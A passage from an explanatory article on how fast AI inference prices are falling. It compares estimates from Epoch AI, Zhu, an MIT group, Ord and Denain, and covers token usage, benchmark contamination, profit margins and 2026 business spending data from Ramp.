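| *The Price of Progress*, algorithms only | 3 | 7.6 |
| Zhu, quality-adjusted prices | 2.1 | 11.4 |
| Du, economy tier | 1.9 | 13.2 |
| Du, mid tier | 1.6 | 18.6 |

Google's 3.4 months is almost the same as Roodman's average, and OpenAI's 5.8 months is close to the rate for two-year-old performance levels. Both rates are plausible, but the matches are weak confirmation because the estimates in the table are so spread out that almost any figure between one and six months would have been close to one of them.

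The studies also share a data source, Artificial Analysis. Benaich relied on it, the MIT group took its prices from it, and Epoch AI used it in 2025 for 27 of its 36 distinct prices, most of its benchmark scores and the 3-to-1 blend. If Artificial Analysis' listed prices differ from what customers really pay, all of these estimates have the same error, and comparing them with each other won't reveal it. The WeirdML costs come from separate test runs, so they are a more independent check, and they point to a faster decline than either of Benaich's figures.

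Capability per dollar and the price of a fixed level of performance can change at different rates. If a company doubles its best score without changing its price, its capability per dollar doubles, but the price of reaching the old score stays the same.

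## What do the falling-price estimates leave out?

A customer's bill depends on the number of tokens a job takes as well as the price per token. Suppose a job takes 10,000 tokens at $10 per million, so it costs 10 cents. A year later the price has fallen by 90%, to $1 per million, but the customer has switched to a reasoning model that writes 100,000 tokens for the same job, so it still costs 10 cents.

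### More tokens for each task

*AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up* (Watkins, 2026) cites a study of eight leading models in which coding agents used roughly a thousand times as many tokens as an equivalent chat request. Most of the cost came from text the agents had already read and sent again at each step. The same task could take up to 30 times as many tokens in one run as in another.

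Token prices can also mislead in the other direction, by rising while a given level of performance gets cheaper. In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain compares how two OpenAI models scored about 27% on FrontierMath. o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. The token count fell almost ninefold but the cost fell only about threefold, so each of GPT-5.2's tokens must have cost nearly three times as much.

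Roodman and Bye's 13-fold estimate largely answers this objection, because it counts dollars per question. But answering a benchmark question isn't the same as finishing a job. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article commented that real work also involves retries, checking software and a person who approves the result, and predicted that the cost of completed work would fall much more slowly. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) includes the retries in its formula:

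cost per completed task = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) × expected attempts

Suppose an attempt uses 30 cents' worth of tokens and succeeds 90% of the time, and a person spends $5 worth of time checking each attempt. A completed task then costs about $5.89. If tokens become ten times cheaper, the task costs about $5.59, only 5% less.

### A price index for the whole market

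Zhu tried to measure prices across the whole market, using 21,024 listed prices for 3,208 models. The first version of the study estimated that quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, which gave the halving time of 11.4 months quoted earlier. A revision in November 2026 lowered the rate to 0.51 because the first version had included a month of prices from a different source.

A log point is a change of one in the natural logarithm of a price. A fall of 0.51 log points a year multiplies the price by e^−0.51, or 0.60, so prices fall 40% a year and halve about every 16 months. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.11 to 0.89 log points, or a fall of 10% to 59% a year. Epoch AI's 13-fold decline is 2.56 log points.

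The listed prices of individual models fell by only 0.07 log points a year. Companies mostly left the prices of existing models alone and brought out better ones at similar prices. To capture that improvement, Zhu estimated how much more a capable model costs than a weaker one on sale at the same time, then used this premium to value the rise in average capability:

change in quality-adjusted price = change in average price − (premium for capability × change in average capability)

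In log terms, the average listed price rose by 0.07 a year and the gain in capability was worth 0.58, so the price adjusted for capability fell by 0.51 a year. Half of that decline came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, and the adjusted price didn't fall at all between January and July 2026.

An index like this can fall more slowly than the cheapest price at each level of performance. If ten equally capable models each cost $10 and an eleventh is released at $1, the lowest price drops by 90%, but the average (a geometric mean, since the index uses logs) drops by only 19%, to about $8.11. Only customers who switch to the new model get the 90% price cut.

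But averaging doesn't explain most of the gap between Zhu and Epoch AI. Zhu also tracked the price of the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability. That price fell only about 1.6-fold a year (0.46 log points) for models above the January 2025 median and 2.3-fold (0.84 log points) for models above the 75th percentile. The two studies cover different periods and performance levels, and Epoch AI's researchers could choose the cheapest reasoning setting for each score, which a token price doesn't reflect.

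Zhu's index also gives a model that nobody uses the same weight as a popular one. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, weighting by tokens used increased the estimated rate of decline from 1.94 to 3.07 log points a year. The main index may therefore understate how quickly prices fell for the models people used, though this check covers only one marketplace.

Zhu's revision withdraws the first version's result on the price per completed task. Artificial Analysis had measured the models' token use only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply those counts to every earlier month. Depending on the method, the estimated price per task rose by 0.79 or 0.31 log points a year or fell by 0.48, and every interval included zero. Zhu's data therefore can't establish whether finished work is still getting cheaper.

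### The rising cost of the best performance

A fixed level of performance gets cheaper, but many customers want the best model available, which has become more expensive to run. *The Price of Progress*, a paper from an MIT group, tracked the record-holding models on GPQA Diamond, AIME and SWE-bench Verified, and found that the cost of running them on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. This can happen even as tokens get cheaper. If the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the record score costs ten times as much. The range is rough because it is based on only seven record-holders on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other tests.

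The group also estimated how much of the progress on each benchmark was associated with higher spending. Among models on the cost–performance frontier, holding cost fixed cut the rate of improvement by about half on GPQA Diamond but by only about 15% on AIME.

The philosopher Toby Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) uses data from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. Dividing the model's cost for such a task by the task's length gives an hourly rate that can be compared with a human engineer's, which was about $120 in METR's data.

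Ord found that models cost less per hour on short tasks than on tasks near their limits. Grok 4 cost 40 cents an hour at its most efficient point but $13 where its performance began to level off. OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour at its most efficient point and $350 on tasks at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates, which Ord called moderate evidence that these rates were rising exponentially.

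That evidence is weak. Ord had only a few models, didn't plot their costs against release dates, and noted that METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from those of o1. The method probably also overstates the rates. A model's horizon depends partly on its successes at much longer tasks, so the budget has to cover those expensive tasks, but Ord divided the budget by the shorter horizon.

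Ord argued separately that high inference costs would last. Companies increasingly improve their models through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results during training. Ord claimed that this mostly teaches models to make use of longer outputs. A company can spread the one-time cost of training over all its customers, but long outputs cost money each time a model produces them.

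Ord also argued that reinforcement learning is an inefficient substitute for longer outputs. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times more computation for inference raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The gain from reinforcement learning was roughly half as large, so matching the gain from inference would take two successive 100-fold increases in training computation, or 10,000 times as much.

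Denain agreed that new abilities often start out expensive, but argued that their cost then falls. Companies can train smaller models to imitate larger ones, teach models to reason more briefly and run them on better chips. Denain estimated that, very roughly, these changes together cut the cost of a given capability 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it costs $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Denain also doubted the 10,000-fold figure, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes and because better training methods could change the slopes.

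Much of this disagreement is about how long buyers have to wait, since Ord also expected costs to fall after a delay. That delay can keep growing even if costs fall quickly. Suppose buyers will pay a fixed amount for a task, the launch cost of the best performance triples each year, and the cost of any given level then falls tenfold a year. Each year's best level takes about six months longer to become affordable than the previous year's, so affordable performance advances at about two thirds of the frontier's pace. If launch costs rise 18-fold a year and then fall only fivefold a year, it advances at about a third of the frontier's pace. Both writers could therefore be right, because each ability could soon become cheap while the gap between the best AI and what most customers can afford keeps widening.

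### Contaminated benchmarks

Contamination happens when a benchmark's questions end up in a model's training data. The model can then score well by reproducing memorized answers instead of solving the problems. This can distort fixed-performance prices because a single cheap model can set the price of a given score. If that model was trained on the questions, the price of the score can fall even though the ability it is meant to measure is no cheaper.

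Small models can have this kind of advantage without any leak. Denain notes that models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. Denain also suspects that Epoch AI's 2025 study was unusually vulnerable to contamination and to companies optimizing for particular tests.

Zhu checked the ten benchmarks that anchor the study's capability scale. The planned test compared models released before and after a benchmark's publication, but seven of the ten benchmarks were older than nearly every model in the data. A second test looked for benchmarks that were unusually easy or hard for models from particular years, given those models' overall ability. It flagged six of the nine benchmarks it could examine. Contamination could explain this pattern, but so could other differences between models from different years.

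Removing the six suspect benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of models. The old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998, where 1 means an identical order. The effect on the price index was much larger, though it depended on how Zhu handled the uncertainty in each model's estimated capability:

| Treatment of uncertainty | All ten benchmarks | Six removed | Change in yearly decline |
|---|---|---|---|
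| Zhu's planned method | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Statistical correction for measurement error | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| No adjustment | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 |

The figures are log points a year. The change under the planned method isn't statistically distinguishable from zero, while the other two are.

A quality-adjusted price depends on how far apart the models are on a capability scale, not just on their order. Suppose a cheap model costs $1 and an expensive one $4, and they are two points apart. Each point is then worth a doubling in price. If the average model improves by one point in a year while its price stays the same, the quality-adjusted price halves. Now suppose a revised scale puts the two models four points apart without changing any model's rank or price, and the average improvement is still one point. Each point is then worth only a factor of 1.41, so the quality-adjusted price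 falls by 29%.

Removing the suspect benchmarks from Zhu's data had the same effect. Models still improved by about as much, but the estimated premium for each unit of capability fell by roughly half under the last two methods. Fixed-performance prices are less vulnerable to this problem because they don't use these distances.

Even without the six benchmarks, Zhu's central estimates show quality-adjusted prices falling about five times as fast as the prices of individual models. This suggests that bad tests don't fully explain the decline, though two of the three intervals now include zero.

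### Prices that move without any technical gain

Prices reflect profit margins as well as costs:

price = cost / (1 − margin)

Suppose a model costs $2 per million tokens to run. A company that charges $6 has a margin of 67%. If a competitor forces the company to cut its price to $1.50, its margin falls to −33% and customers pay a quarter of the old price, although the model is no cheaper to run.

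Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article suspected that subsidies like this explain part of AI's falling price, since investors have let AI companies make large losses. But subsidies can't easily explain a long decline. A price that falls 13-fold a year falls about 2,200-fold in three years. If a company had gone from breaking even to selling at a tenth of its cost in that time, the subsidy would explain a factor of 10 and leave a factor of 220 unexplained. Subsidies can explain a much larger share of a decline over a few months.

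Epoch AI interpreted the price falls up to March 2025 as a sign of both stronger competition and large gains in efficiency. Later evidence from one company points toward efficiency. Anthropic's margin rose from −94% in 2024 to about 40% in 2025, according to Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026), which means its spending per dollar of revenue fell from $1.94 to about 60 cents. If its average price stayed the same, its costs per token fell by about 69%, and if its price halved, they fell by about 85%. A shift toward more profitable products could explain some of this improvement, but growing subsidies could not explain any of it.

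The same article also says that AI labs' margins were still negative, according to PitchBook, and that OpenAI was likely to burn through $14 billion in 2026. Outsiders can only estimate what a model costs to run. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) examined GPT-5's finances in January, in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, and had to raise their estimate of its inference costs in March.

Competition clearly lowered some prices in 2026. In July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% three weeks after launch, during what Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* called a full-scale price war. Roodman and Bye's 725-fold example ends with Luna. If the calculation used the reduced price, the launch price would have given 145-fold; if it used the launch price, the reduced price would give 3,625-fold.

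### What companies paid in 2026

Listed prices don't reflect discounts or which models customers choose. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* uses spending data from the American businesses on its expense-management platform. The average price they paid per million tokens fell by 41%, from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in September, a halving time of about eight months. March was a peak, so the decline looks steeper than it would from a typical month.

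Other data show a similar fall. Phillips (2026) reports in *The AI boom has a new complication* that by late October, Ramp's index was 48% below its peak and a separate index from Silicon Data had dropped 54% since late May. These indexes are averages over whatever customers bought, so they can fall without any model getting cheaper. Suppose a company splits its tokens equally between a $2 model and a $0.50 model, for an average of $1.25. If it shifts to using the cheaper model for 80% of its tokens, its average drops 36% to $0.80, even though neither model's price has changed.

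*The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, attributed the 41% fall to both price cuts and customers choosing simpler models. The most advanced models' share of tokens fell from 53% in early August to 45% by September. Agents also lower the average price a company pays per token, because so much of their input is cheap cached text, but they can still raise its total bill.

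Customers also don't always move to the cheapest model for a given ability. In April 2026, businesses on Ramp paid $2.31 per million tokens for GPT-4o, released in 2024, and $1.00 for the much newer Claude Opus 4.6. Some of that difference may come from how they used the two models, but companies that had built products on GPT-4o weren't getting the price declines that the studies describe.

Cheaper tokens don't guarantee a smaller bill. After a 41% price cut, a company's bill still rises if its usage grows by more than 69%. According to Watkins, Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, after 5,000 engineers adopted a coding agent that cost $500 to $2,000 per person per month. At those rates, the agent would cost $30 million to $120 million a year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue across all customers rose from $13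 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion a year later.

That growth may have begun to slow among Ramp's customers. In August 2026, monthly spending per employee at the top 1% of firms fell 9.7% to $7,205, though Ramp cautions that summer holidays could explain the drop. Then, for the first time in Ramp's data, businesses used more tokens for two months without spending more. Kharazian told Phillips that customers switch readily when a new model appears, and that billions of dollars can move between providers within a month.
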